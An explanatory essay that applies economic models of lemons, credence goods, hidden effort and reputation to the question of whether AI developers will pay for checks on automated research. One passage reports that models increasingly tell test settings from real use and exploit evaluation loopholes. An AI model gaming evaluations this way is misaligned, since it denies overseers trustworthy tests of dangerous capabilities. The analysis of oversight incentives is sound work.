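# Why competing firms underinvest in quality checks buyers cannot see, and whether AI developers will pay to check automated research

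## What buyers can see, and who loses when a check is skipped

Firms that sell complicated products spend money looking for their own mistakes. A carmaker crash-tests a new model, and a software firm has a second programmer read the first one's code. Each of these is a check, meaning a costly step that tests whether a result or product is sound. Buyers can look up published crash-test results, but they can't tell whether a second programmer read the code, because the program they install looks the same either way. Since about 1970, economists have studied markets with asymmetric information, in which the seller knows more about quality than the buyer. In many of their models, competing firms spend too little on quality, even though buyers would gladly pay for more.

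The same problem now arises for AI developers, the companies that train large general-purpose AI models. A growing part of their work is automated research, meaning experiments, code, analysis and proofs that AI systems mostly produce while people direct or review the work. Developers have to decide how much of this output to check, and checking takes staff time, computing power and weeks of delay. How much they will spend on checking depends on who can see the check and who loses when a fault goes undetected.

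### Qualities seen before purchase, after use, or never

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson sorted product qualities by when buyers learn about them, a distinction he restated in *Advertising as Information* (1974). Buyers can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before they pay. They discover experience qualities only by using the product, and Nelson's example is the taste of a brand of canned tuna. With an experience good, a buyer's main influence over the seller is the choice of whether to buy again, which comes only after the first purchase.

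Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after use. Economists have since used the term in two ways, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In the usage they adopt, the buyer does not know what he needs, although he notices afterwards how well off he is. For example, a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Other economists use the term when the buyer knows what he wants but never finds out whether he got it, as with organic food or tuna from boats that spare dolphins. A can of tuna may therefore have both an experience quality (its taste) and a credence quality (how the crew caught the fish).

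Dulleck and colleagues list software provision as a prime example of a credence good, alongside car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city. Checks on research fit both usages of the term. Whether a developer ran a check is a fact about how it made the product, like the method used to catch a fish, and most customers could not say how much checking the product needed.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the advice that if a mechanic says he must replace a part, the customer should ask him to put the old one in the trunk. The old part is evidence that he replaced it, and a customer who understands cars can also judge whether it needed replacing. Without such evidence, the mechanic can charge for a repair he never made or make one nobody needed. He can also do less than the car needs, which economists call undertreatment.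 This is the main worry with research checks, because a developer can skip a check and still sell the product as checked. The developer has no equivalent of the old part to give the buyer as evidence.

### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that when buyers cannot see quality, honest sellers can be harmed as well as buyers, and the market can even be destroyed. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The argument is easiest to follow with only two levels of quality, as in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the Nobel memorial prize that Akerlof shared that year.

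Let a share λ of the cars be lemons and the rest good. Buyers value a lemon at w<sub>L</sub> and a good car at w<sub>H</sub>. The present owners value them at v<sub>L</sub> and v<sub>H</sub>, in each case less than buyers do, so every sale could leave both sides better off. Since buyers cannot tell the cars apart, all cars sell at one price, and no sensible buyer pays more than the value of the average car:

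w̄ = λw<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ)w<sub>H</sub>

If v<sub>H</sub> is greater than w̄, the owners of good cars keep them. Then only lemons come to market, and buyers who understand this offer no more than w<sub>L</sub>.

To illustrate the condition, suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. If half the cars are lemons, the average car is worth $7,000 to buyers. That is less than a good car is worth to its owner, so owners of good cars withdraw, and each withdrawal forgoes a $2,000 gain. If a quarter are lemons, the average is $8,500 and good cars still sell. Good cars stop selling once more than a third of the cars are lemons.

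With many grades of quality, the outcome can be worse. In Akerlof's model, quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, owners value a car at x, and buyers value it at 1.5x. At any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p offer them for sale, so the average quality on sale is p/2. Buyers value that average at 0.75p, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, the average quality stays at 1, which buyers value at only 1.5. No cars are sold, even though buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does.

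Akerlof argued that the market fails because the reward for quality is spread across all sellers. Buyers judge by the average, so a seller who offers something better raises the average slightly for everyone and gets almost none of the benefit. A dishonest seller lowers the average at the other sellers' expense, which drives out honest business. Akerlof therefore counted that lost business as a cost of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose.

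In Akerlof's used-car market, cars are good or bad before anyone offers them for sale, and the harm comes from which ones reach the market. A developer, by contrast, decides whether to check, so its problem is moral hazard, the temptation to do less than promised when the other side cannot observe the effort. Darby (1975), in *Qualitative Information, Reputation, and Monopolistic Competition*, analysed qualities that buyer and seller both know after the sale but that neither can prove to a disinterested outsider at a reasonable cost, so no court can enforce a promise about them. Darby concluded that if buyers and sellers also meet at random, with no brand names to remember, competition leaves only the cheap, low-quality version in production. Buyers in his setting at least find out what they bought, while customers of a developer that skipped a check may not.

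Both economists expected markets to produce remedies. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Darby put most weight on reputation and warned that an unlimited guarantee creates a moral hazard of its own, because car owners who never pay for repairs drive less carefully.

### Checks on automated research

Suppose an AI system proposes a change to a developer's method for training models, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports an improvement. The developer could run at least five kinds of check on that result. Some would be much easier than others to skip without anyone finding out.

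| Check | What it involves | Who could tell that the developer skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | A second programmer or AI system reads the experiment's code for errors | Colleagues who can open the approval records |
| Replication | A separate team repeats the experiment, ideally with fresh code | Colleagues, because a second run uses staff and computing power |
| Rerunning on held-out data | Researchers test the result on data that played no part in producing it | Colleagues who know the history of the data, or an outsider who alone holds the data |
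| Formal proof | A proof-checking program verifies each step of a mathematical argument | Anyone who asks for the proof file and runs the program |
| Expert reading | A specialist reads the work and judges whether the conclusions follow | The specialist; everyone else sees a signature at most |

Formal proof comes closest to a search quality, meaning one that buyers can judge before paying, because a sceptical buyer can repeat the whole check with little effort. But it applies only to mathematical claims, and much research on AI is experimental. A person must also confirm that the formal statement means what the developer says it means.

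Expert reading is the hardest of the five to observe. A manager can require a signature on every report and still not know whether the reader spent two days on it or ten minutes. Code review has the same weakness. Misuse of held-out data is subtler. If a researcher tries forty variants on data that was supposed to stay untouched and reports the best one, the figure looks just like one obtained honestly.

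Customers are much less able than colleagues to tell whether a developer skipped a check. They can sometimes test the finished product, and they can attempt a replication if the developer publishes enough detail and they can afford the computing power. If the replication failed, they would learn that the result was wrong but not whether the developer had skipped a check, because careful reviewers also miss errors.

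Even proof that a test took place doesn't show that it would have caught a dangerous capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. It also says that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. Developers therefore decide for themselves whether to run many checks and what to disclose about them.

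### Three bearers of loss

The developer, its customers and third parties share the damage from a faulty result that goes undetected. The developer may train its next model with a method that does not work, or spend months building on a finding that was really a bug. A customer may rely on a defective model for its accounts or software. A faulty safety test could also lead a developer to release a model that criminals can use to break into hospital computers, harming patients who neither made nor bought the product.

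An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Letting customers inspect every check would not solve this problem, because they would pay for the checks that protect them but have little reason of their own to pay for those that protect strangers.

The hidden-quality problem is weakest where the developer uses its own research, because the developer is then also the buyer. It knows whether it ran the check, and it suffers if the result is wrong. Medicine offers a rough parallel. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The gap is only suggestive, since physicians and their families may also differ from other patients in health and habits, but it is what one would expect if sellers find it harder to mislead knowledgeable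 buyers.

Managers inside the company have some of the same problem as buyers. A research team under deadline knows more about its shortcuts than the managers who rely on its report, and when an AI system did most of the work, the team itself may not know where the weak points are. But unlike customers, the company can inspect its own records, demand a second run and dismiss people.

### An invented example

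The figures below are invented. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that relies partly on automated research. For $10m, it can run a check that cuts the chance of a serious hidden flaw from 5% to 1%. Such a flaw would cost $1,000m in total, split unequally among the three groups.

| Who bears the loss | Cost of a flaw | Expected loss without the check | Expected loss with the check | Expected saving |
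|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100m | $5m | $1m | $4m |
| Customers | $300m | $15m | $3m | $12m |
| Third parties | $600m | $30m | $6m | $24m |
| Total | $1,000m | $50m | $10m | $40m |

The check costs $10m and prevents $40m in losses, so society would gain $30m from it. Only $4m of those losses would fall on the developer, so a developer that looks only at its own losses skips the check.

Suppose now that customers can see whether the check took place. They would pay up to $12m more for a checked release, and the developer needs only $6m from them to break even. At a premium of $8m, for example, the developer gains $2m and its customers gain $4m. The check goes ahead because it saves the developer and customers a combined $16m, which is more than it costs. Third parties also get their $24m of protection, even though neither the developer nor its customers took them into account.

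If customers cannot see the check, the bargain fails, even if nobody is unusually dishonest. Suppose they pay the $8m premium because the developer promises to check. The developer can keep the premium, skip the check to save $10m, and accept an extra $4m of expected loss, which leaves it $6m better off than if it had kept its promise. Customers who can work this out will refuse to pay the premium, and the developer then has only its own $4m of avoided losses to weigh against the $10m cost of checking.

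The price of the check matters as much as its visibility. Suppose a check costs c and lowers the probability of a flaw by Δ, and a flaw costs the developer D, its customers C and third parties T. The developer pays for the check unprompted if ΔD is greater than c. If customers can see the check, the developer pays with their help when Δ(D + C) is greater than c. Society gains whenever Δ(D + C + T) is greater than c. At $3m, the developer would buy the check for its own benefit. At $20m, it would skip the check even if customers were fully informed, because the check would save the developer and its customers only $16m, and society would forgo a gain of $20m.

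Customers learn little from using the product, because an unchecked release is sound 95% of the time anyway. Suppose a customer initially thinks the developer is equally likely to check always or never, and that every flaw eventually comes to light. One flawless release raises her confidence that the developer checks from 50% to 51%, and ten raise it to about 60%. A flaw in the first release would lower it to 17%, but even a developer that never checks produces a flawed release only once in twenty. If some flaws never surface, or nobody traces them to the research behind the model, she learns even less, and the product is closer to a credence good than to an experience good.

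## Models of services whose quality the buyer cannot judge

The owner of a used car in Akerlof's model decides only whether to sell it. A mechanic has more room to cheat, because he chooses the repair, describes it to the customer and writes the bill. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 model is about sellers of this kind, and it reproduces most earlier results on credence goods. In the model, price competition is enough to keep sellers honest if several conditions hold. Some of the most important conditions do not hold for an AI developer that sells a release as checked.

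### Two faults and two repairs

A driver's car has broken down, and the driver knows only the probability h that the fault is major rather than minor. A garage can find out by diagnosing the car, which costs the driver d in time and fees. The cheap repair costs the garage c<sub>L</sub> and fixes only a minor fault. The expensive repair costs c<sub>H</sub> and fixes either. The driver values a working car at v and a broken one at zero. Garages post a price for each repair in advance. The driver then picks a garage, which diagnoses the fault, recommends a repair, works on the car and bills the driver.

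Suppose, for illustration, that half of all faults are major, and that a minor repair costs the garage $100 and a major one $300. A running car is worth $500, and a diagnosis costs $20. If the garage repaired honestly and charged only its costs, the average repair bill would be $200, and the average driver would come out $280 ahead after also paying for the diagnosis.

After the repair, the driver observes only whether the car runs. Of the four combinations of fault and repair, only a major fault with the cheap repair leaves the car broken. Economists call this undertreatment. Giving a minor fault the expensive repair is overtreatment, which wastes $200, and the driver cannot tell, because the car runs. The garage can also do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one, which is overcharging. This moves money from the driver to the garage but wastes nothing unless drivers who fear inflated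 bills put off repairs.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer then vary whether two conditions hold. Under liability, a garage cannot supply the cheap repair when the car needs the expensive one. Under verifiability, it cannot bill for the expensive repair when it did the cheap one. This gives four cases, shown here for several competing garages with the numbers above.

| Conditions that hold | Temptation that remains | Competitive prices | Driver's average gain |
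|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability only | The wrong repair, in either direction | $100 and $300 | $280 |
| Liability only | Overcharging | $200 for either repair | $280 |
| Both | Overtreatment | For example, $150 and $250 | $280 |
| Neither | Undertreatment and overcharging | $100, and every car gets the cheap repair | $130 |

### How prices keep a garage honest

With verifiability alone, the driver can confirm which repair the garage did but has no claim against it if that was the wrong one. The garage therefore chooses the repair with the higher mark-up, which is the price minus the cost. If it charges $150 for the cheap repair and $320 for the expensive one, it makes $50 on the first and $20 on the second, so it gives every car the cheap repair and half of them stay broken. If it charges $150 and $400, the expensive repair has the higher mark-up and every car gets that. In both cases,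 a driver who works out the garage's incentives expects to gain only $80.

Equal mark-ups remove the problem, because the garage then earns the same whatever it recommends. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that a garage with nothing to gain from cheating does the right repair. Slight guilt about cheating would produce the same result. Honest advice is worth more to drivers, so they will pay more for it. A garage that charged $300 and $500 would earn $200 on every car, at least twice what it made under either of the other price lists. Its customers would still expect to gain $80. Garages therefore choose equal mark-ups out of self-interest, and competition pushes both mark-ups down to zero. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that repair shops charging a uniform hourly rate may be an example of equal mark-ups.

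They also doubt that customers would always accept such prices. If a car needs either a fuse or an engine, equal mark-ups require the garage to make the same dollar profit on each, and most people would call that much profit on a fuse a rip-off.

Now suppose that only liability holds, so the garage has to get the car running but the driver cannot see what it did. The garage has no reason to overtreat, since it could do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one. It will always bill the higher of its two prices, so drivers look only at that price and garages compete on it alone. At $200, a garage loses $100 on each major fault and makes $100 on each minor one. Health maintenance organisations, which treat their members for a fixed fee, charge roughly this way. Dulleck and Kerschbamer link the weakness of liability in medicine to complaints that these organisations undertreat patients.

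When both conditions hold, the garage can still do an expensive repair on a car with a minor fault, but it has no reason to if its mark-up on the expensive repair is no higher than on the cheap one. A taxi fare with a fixed charge and a meter works a little like this, because the fixed charge rewards the driver for making many trips instead of taking one passenger the long way round.

When neither condition holds, the garage does the cheap repair on every car and bills for the expensive one. Competition brings the price down to $100, the cost of the cheap repair. A garage cannot win customers by offering the expensive repair at $300, because drivers know it would make $200 more by doing the cheap one instead. Drivers whose cars have major faults therefore cannot get the expensive repair, even though they would pay the extra $200 for a car that runs.

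The market can disappear. If 80% of faults are major, a repair that cures only minor ones is worth $100 on average, less than the $120 that the diagnosis and repair cost. Drivers therefore don't take their cars in, although honest service would leave them $220 better off on average. This is Akerlof's result again, except that here the garages choose the low quality.

In all four cases, the driver can at least tell that the garage did something to the car. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out in a footnote that if he cannot, the garage does nothing and the market fails whatever the value of v. A skipped check is closest to this version. Customers still receive a working AI model, so the market for models survives, but nobody can sell the check as an extra.

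### The assumptions behind the good results

The efficient outcomes in the first three cases depend on customers being alike, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede they never really are. If a garage has no competitors and its drivers differ in how likely they are to have a major fault, it can earn more by carefully diagnosing the drivers who probably have minor faults and selling the others an expensive repair without a serious diagnosis. Competition between garages removes this distortion.

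They also assume that the garage that diagnoses the fault also repairs it. This matters most when only liability holds. If drivers can leave after the diagnosis, a rival can offer the cheap repair alone for $150 and send major faults elsewhere. A driver who tries this rival first expects to spend $205 including diagnosis, against $220 at a garage that charges $200 for either repair. The ordinary garages are left with the major faults and must charge $300. Half of all drivers then pay for two diagnoses, which wastes $10 per driver on average. Under verifiability, the price of each repair already follows its cost, so a rival gains nothing by offering only the cheap one.

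Drivers must also know what repairs cost the garage to work out the mark-ups from the prices. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a model by Hilger in which garages have different costs and drivers cannot tell which garages have which costs. One type of garage can then gain by copying the other's price list, and garages are no longer completely honest. Customers of an AI developer are in a similar position, since few of them could estimate what a replication costs.

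Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude that the effect of liability depends less on the model's assumptions than the effect of verifiability does. In a laboratory test with 936 participants, verifiability improved efficiency much less than the model predicts. But liability is difficult to apply. A badly repaired car, for example, may run for a few weeks and then break down for an unrelated reason.

### When the expert has to make an effort

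In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 model, a garage learns what is wrong with a car as soon as it looks. They deliberately leave out the possibility that the garage doesn't bother to look properly. A developer that skips a check fits this omitted case, because it fails to look for flaws rather than concealing ones it has found.

*Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) models a customer who needs one particular service out of a very large number. An expert has to work to identify the right one, but the customer cannot observe that work or make payment depend on whether the service succeeds. All the services cost the same to provide and sell at the same price, so an expert who knows which one the customer needs has no reason to lie. However, the expert is tempted to skip the work and guess.

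The customer visits experts one at a time, and each visit costs him something. An expert quotes one price for the diagnosis and another for the service. If the customer agrees to the diagnosis, he hears a recommendation and then either buys the service or visits another expert.

Experts in this market cannot all stay careful, because customers would then not pay for second opinions, and without second opinions experts would have no reason to be careful. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain that when prices are fixed and the costs of effort and search are not too large, the model has three equilibria. In one, experts make no effort and customers leave at once. In the other two, experts are careful with some probability, higher in one than in the other, and customers look for two matching recommendations. There are so many possible services that two guesses will not match, so customers can infer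 from a match that both experts did the work.

Low prices can discourage careful diagnosis. An expert collects the same diagnosis fee whether careful or not, so the reward for care is the profit from selling the service. An expert who guesses misses that profit because no other expert will confirm the guess. Suppose careful diagnosis costs an expert $40. A customer who wants two matching answers consults two careful experts and buys from one of them, so each makes the sale about half the time. If the profit on the service is $100, care earns an average of $50, more than its $40 cost. If competition cuts the profit to $70, care earns an average of only $35, and the expert does better to take the fee and guess.

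Experts still have reason to undercut each other, because a customer who gets two identical recommendations can buy from the cheaper expert. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky found that the market outcome is worse than the best achievable while effort stays hidden (the second best), and that limiting price competition would raise total welfare. In an earlier working-paper version, they reported the same shortfall under every type of contract they considered, and in some cases no gains from trade at all.

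A high price does not buy care by itself. If customers never compare recommendations, a higher price simply pays the guesser more.

### When a second opinion helps

Second opinions have to be cheap enough for customers to seek them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that in a laboratory test of a simplified version of the model, the option of a second opinion increased both trade and the share of correct treatments, and a lower search cost made the market more efficient. However, a Swiss field experiment found no statistically significant effect when a patient signaled that he was seeking other opinions. The patient, who needed no dental treatment, visited 180 dentists. Treatment was recommended by 27% of the dentists he told that he was also waiting for advice from other dentists online, and by 29% of the rest.

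In four experiments, Sah and Loewenstein (*Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*) found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available. The bias grew when they knew the second opinion was poor and shrank when they knew it was good.

Agreement between two experts is also informative only if they could not easily have agreed by accident. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky ensure this by assuming an unlimited number of possible services. In many research checks, however, reviewers only answer whether something is wrong, and two who skip the reading will both say no. A developer would learn more by asking two teams to compute a result without seeing each other's figure. Even then, a match would mean less if both teams relied on the same AI system, since both might have inherited the same mistake.

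Another remedy is to separate diagnosis from treatment, so that whoever looks for the fault does not profit from the repair. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, by Bester and Dahm, analyses hidden diagnostic effort when payment can depend only on the customer's own judgement of whether the treatment worked. It shows that separation always makes the fully efficient outcome achievable. But the customer in this model judges the result, and a customer who receives one flawless AI release learns almost nothing about whether the developer checked it.

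### The $12m that customers keep in their pockets

In the invented example of the $10m check, customers valued the check at $12m but would not pay for a claim they could not confirm. A larger premium would not solve this, because the developer collects it whether or not it runs the check. Skipping the check leaves the developer $6m better off whether customers pay $8m or $80m. The developer also faces rivals who make the same claim, skip the check and can charge less.

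Once customers can confirm the check, any premium between $6m and $12m benefits both them and the developer. The $6m gap is also the most that the two sides together could afford to spend on confirmation. If an outsider had to repeat the entire check for $10m, the deal would no longer be worthwhile. If the outsider could inspect the records and rerun a sample for $2m, the developer and its customers would have $4m left to share.

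Buyers do not always gain when verification becomes cheaper. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models an expert who sets prices before a customer decides whether to verify the recommendation. The customer gains only when the cost of verification is intermediate. When it is prohibitively expensive the customer gains nothing, and when it is free the expert sets prices that capture the whole benefit. Verification may still benefit society when customers gain nothing from it, but they would have little reason to campaign for it.

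For the premium to encourage thorough checking, customers must also be able to tell a thorough check from a superficial one. Suppose they see only a signed report, so the developer can satisfy them with a superficial check that costs $1m and catches nothing. With an $8m premium, the developer gains $7m from the superficial check but only $2m from the thorough one, which costs $10m and saves $4m in expected losses. Customers who understand this will not pay a premium for a signed report.

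Liability would lead the developer to run the check even if no one could see it. If the developer had to compensate its customers in full, it would bear $16m of loss that the check could avoid, so it would spend the $10m, provided that customers could trace the flaw and the developer could afford the damages.

### Certificates that only some users understand

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, examines how far outside certification can make a check visible to buyers. In its setup, two AI firms each choose between a low-quality model and a more reliable one, which is slower, costs more to run and requires a fixed investment. A firm with the reliable model can buy a certificate, which is always truthful, but only some users understand it. The rest choose by price, speed and familiarity.

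Suppose reliability is worth $10 to each user, the delay costs each user $2, and the reliable model costs the firm an extra $2 per user to run. Each user who switched would create a net gain of $6. But if only 30% of users understand the certificate, the average user perceives a benefit of $3, or $1 after subtracting the cost of the delay. That $1 doesn't cover the extra $2 the firm spends per user, and the firm must also recover its fixed investment.

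In what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap, both firms offer the low-quality model, although society would be better off if one offered the reliable model. Certificates that more users can understand make the trap less likely. Liability does too, and it does not depend on users' understanding because it changes the firms' costs directly.

The result depends on the assumption that uninformed users ignore reliability when they buy and do not become suspicious when a firm has no certificate. Real buyers may copy better-informed ones or hire someone to read the certificate for them, as large companies often do. The preprint also has no data on how many users understand existing evaluations, so it describes one way certification could fail but does not show how common that failure is.

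### One product for many buyers

The garage examines one car and chooses a repair for it, whereas an AI developer usually sells everyone the same release without diagnosing any customer's needs, a difference Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A bank that uses the model for its accounts and a student who uses it to draft essays both get whatever checking the developer did. That can be too little checking for the bank and too much for the student, and equal mark-ups cannot correct this unless the developer sells separate versions.

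An AI developer's costs also differ from a garage's. A garage pays for each repair separately, so it breaks even when competition drives prices down to cost. A check on a release costs $10m however many customers the developer has. If rivals pushed the price down to the cost of serving one more customer, the developer could not recover any of the $10m, even if everyone could see the check. It needs some protection from price competition, such as customers who would find it inconvenient to switch.

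Confirming quality costs each buyer less when the seller has many buyers. A $2m inspection shared among 10,000 business customers costs each of them $200. But no customer would commission it alone, so someone has to organise the purchase.

The model's version of liability has no close equivalent either. Under it, a car with a major fault always gets the expensive repair, and a driver whose car still won't start knows that the garage failed him. In the invented release, even a thorough check leaves a 1% chance of a serious flaw, so a flaw does not prove that the developer skipped anything.

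The repair model fits better inside the developer. A research manager receives results from AI systems and the teams that direct them. Some results need a quick look and others a full replication, and the team usually knows better than the manager which check a result needs. A team judged by the number of results it finishes will give everything a quick look, and one whose budget grows with every replication will replicate too much. The equal mark-up principle implies that the team should do equally well whichever check it recommends. Computing records can confirm that a replication ran, but not how carefully anyone read the output. On that, the manager faces the same problem as the customer in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model.

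## Models of hidden effort, repeat sales and reputation

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed why paying for measurable output may leave an employer worse off. In their model, employees divide their effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus on the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a research manager who pays a team for each result may get less careful checking, which she cannot see. The same effect can explain why some employers pay fixed wages even though they have good measures of output and their staff respond strongly to bonuses.

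### Rewards for speed and scores

Suppose a researcher has 100 hours to divide between producing new results and checking them. She cares about sound work, so the first hour of checking is worth $50 to her, the second $49, and so on down to nothing. On a fixed salary, she checks for about 50 hours. If her employer adds a bonus for new results that comes to $20 for each hour she spends on them, she stops checking after about 30 hours. If the bonus comes to more than $50 an hour, she does not check at all.

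Automation can make this worse. Suppose she earns the bonus per result, and AI systems double the number of results she gets in an hour. Her bonus then rises from $20 to $40 an hour, and her checking falls from about 30 hours to about 10, while the number of results that need checking more than doubles.

A developer that judged its teams on speed and benchmark scores (a model's results on standard tests) would give them another reason not to check their work. Checking takes time, and it can reveal that a reported improvement was really the result of a bug. The team would then lose credit for the improvement, whereas nobody might ever notice the bug if the team didn't check.

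The company can address this by reducing the bonus or giving the checking to separate staff on fixed salaries. It can also plant known errors in some of the work and count how many the checkers find, which makes their care easier to measure. But it will do these things only if it wants the checks done. Customers cannot plant errors or read the company's records, but they can stop buying from it.

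### A profit worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined how far the threat of losing customers can replace courts and regulators. They assumed that no outsider enforces promises about quality and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. But they also assumed that when a firm cheats a single customer, every customer hears of it before the next purchase and nobody trusts the firm's promises again.

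Even then, the threat does not deter cheating if competition has driven the price down to cost. A firm that makes no profit on honest sales loses nothing when its customers leave, and it gains the one-time saving from cheating. Firms therefore keep their promises only if the price is far enough above cost that their future profits exceed the gain from cheating once. The lowest such price is the quality-assuring price. Klein and Leffler compare the amount above cost to "protection money" that customers pay to make the firm keep its promises.

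A price above cost should attract new firms until the extra profit disappears. But in Klein and Leffler's model, newcomers cannot win customers by charging less, because customers expect any firm that charges less than the quality-assuring price to cheat. Firms compete instead by spending money on things that become worthless if their customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. This spending uses up the extra profit in advance. The firm needs years of sales to earn the money back, and it forfeits that income if it cheats. Expensive advertising can also reassure customers, because it makes sense only for a firm that expects to profit from later sales.

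Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper for an article he published in 1983, explained how competition and the premium can coexist in another way. New firms have no reputation, so they must first sell good products at the price of poor ones. The premium they earn later repays this early loss. If c(q) is the cost of making quality q, c(q<sub>0</sub>) the cost of the lowest quality the law allows, and r the interest rate between one sale and the next, the price is:

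p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q<sub>0</sub>)]

The term in square brackets is what the firm saves by cheating. If cheating saves $100 and the interest rate is 10%, the firm needs a premium of $10 on every sale.

A stricter legal minimum standard raises c(q<sub>0</sub>), the cost of making the lowest quality allowed. Firms then save less by cheating, and customers who want high quality pay less for it. Shapiro found that the best standard is strict enough to exclude some cheap products that a few customers would have preferred.

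### The chance that customers find out

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers always learn that a firm has cheated. To relax this assumption, let φ be the detection probability, the chance that a skipped check comes to light before the next sale. Let m be the profit margin the firm earns on each release by keeping its promise, and let δ be the weight it gives to the next period's profit. If δ is 0.9, a dollar earned on the next release is worth 90 cents today. From here on, Δ is the saving from cheating once, no longer the fall in the chance of a flaw.

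A firm that keeps its customers' trust can expect δm from the next release, δ²m from the one after that, and so on. The total is δm/(1 − δ). A firm that cheats loses this total with probability φ, so it keeps its promise if:

φδm/(1 − δ) ≥ Δ

Rearranged, this gives the smallest margin that keeps the firm honest:

m ≥ (1 − δ)Δ/(δφ)

Shapiro's working paper has an equivalent result, in which the premium grows as quality becomes harder to observe. He gives the example of safety features, which buyers may struggle to judge even after purchase.

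In the invented example of the $10m check, the developer gains $6m by skipping it, so Δ is $6m. The margin is also at most $6m, because customers would pay $12m and the developer needs $6m. With δ at 0.9, a $6m margin on every future release is worth $54m today, so φ must be at least 6/54, or about 11% per release.

| Detection probability per release | Smallest margin that keeps the developer honest | Premium customers would have to pay | Would they pay it? |
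|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.7m | $6.7m | Yes |
| 25% | $2.7m | $8.7m | Yes |
| 11% | $6m | $12m | Only just |
| 5% | $13.3m | $19.3m | No |
| 1% | $66.7m | $72.7m | No |

If only a serious flaw can reveal a skipped check, φ cannot be higher than 5%, because 95% of unchecked releases have no such flaw. Even the 5% row is too optimistic, because it assumes that customers never punish a developer that did check. A checked release still has a serious flaw 1% of the time, so if customers withdraw their trust after any serious flaw, checking raises the developer's chance of keeping that trust only from 95% to 99%. The developer then needs a margin of about $18.2m, three times the most that customers would support.

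A larger customer base helps, because the check costs the same however many people use the release. If doubling the number of customers also doubled their total potential losses, they would together pay up to $24m for the check. The margin could then reach $18m, and a detection probability of about 4% would be enough.

Even certain detection would not make the developer pay for the $20m version of the check, because it costs more than it saves the developer and its original customers together. Third parties would benefit too, but they don't buy from the developer, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Klein and Leffler thought government standards might be the cheaper solution when cheating is very profitable and contracts are hard to write.

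### When rivals undercut the price

The premium also has to survive competition between firms. Kranton, in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that it may not. In her model, firms set their prices, customers choose a firm and pay, and each firm then decides which quality to make. At the end of the period, every customer learns what every firm did, so φ is 100%. If a high-quality unit costs c<sub>H</sub> and a low-quality unit c<sub>L</sub>, the quality-assuring price is:

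p* = c<sub>H</sub> + [(1 − δ)/δ] × (s<sub>max</sub>/s<sub>avg</sub>) × (c<sub>H</sub> − c<sub>L</sub>)

Here s<sub>avg</sub> is the firm's expected market share and s<sub>max</sub> is the largest share it might get in a single period. Their ratio matters because a firm with unusually many customers can cheat them all at once, while its future sales will probably return to normal. Suppose high quality costs $60 a unit, low quality costs $42, and δ is 0.9. The price must be at least $62 if sales are steady, and at least $64 if the firm sometimes attracts twice its usual number of customers.

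Suppose one firm now cuts its price for a single period. Klein and Leffler's customers would treat the low price as a warning of low quality, but Kranton argues that rational customers need not. Cheating saves the firm $18 per customer whatever price they paid, and the profit on later sales deters it from cheating. A firm can therefore cut its price today and still have good reason to deliver high quality. Kranton notes that Shapiro conceded that the customers in his model were not fully rational about new firms.

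Whether the price cut pays depends on how many of the new customers stay. Suppose a firm expects 1,000 customers at $64 and earns $4 on each. It charges $62 for one period and attracts 1,200 customers, so its profit for that period falls from $4,000 to $2,400. Each new customer who stays for good brings later profits worth $36 today. The cut pays if at least 45 of the 200 new customers stay.

Kranton's result requires two conditions. A firm's lasting gain in market share from a discount must outweigh the profit it gives up, and its largest possible share must not rise relative to its average share. When both hold, every firm has a reason to undercut any price at or above p*, but below p* no firm has a reason to maintain high quality. High quality then disappears, even though customers want it and punish every firm that cheats. If most new customers leave once the discount ends, discounting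 is unprofitable and p* can survive.

AI developers may be especially exposed to this problem. In Kranton's model, a discount that brings a temporary rush of customers makes cheating more tempting, because the firm saves money on each unit it sells. An AI developer saves the same amount by skipping a check however many customers it has, so its customers have less reason to distrust a discount. Some customers may also build software around the developer's AI model and stay after the discount ends.

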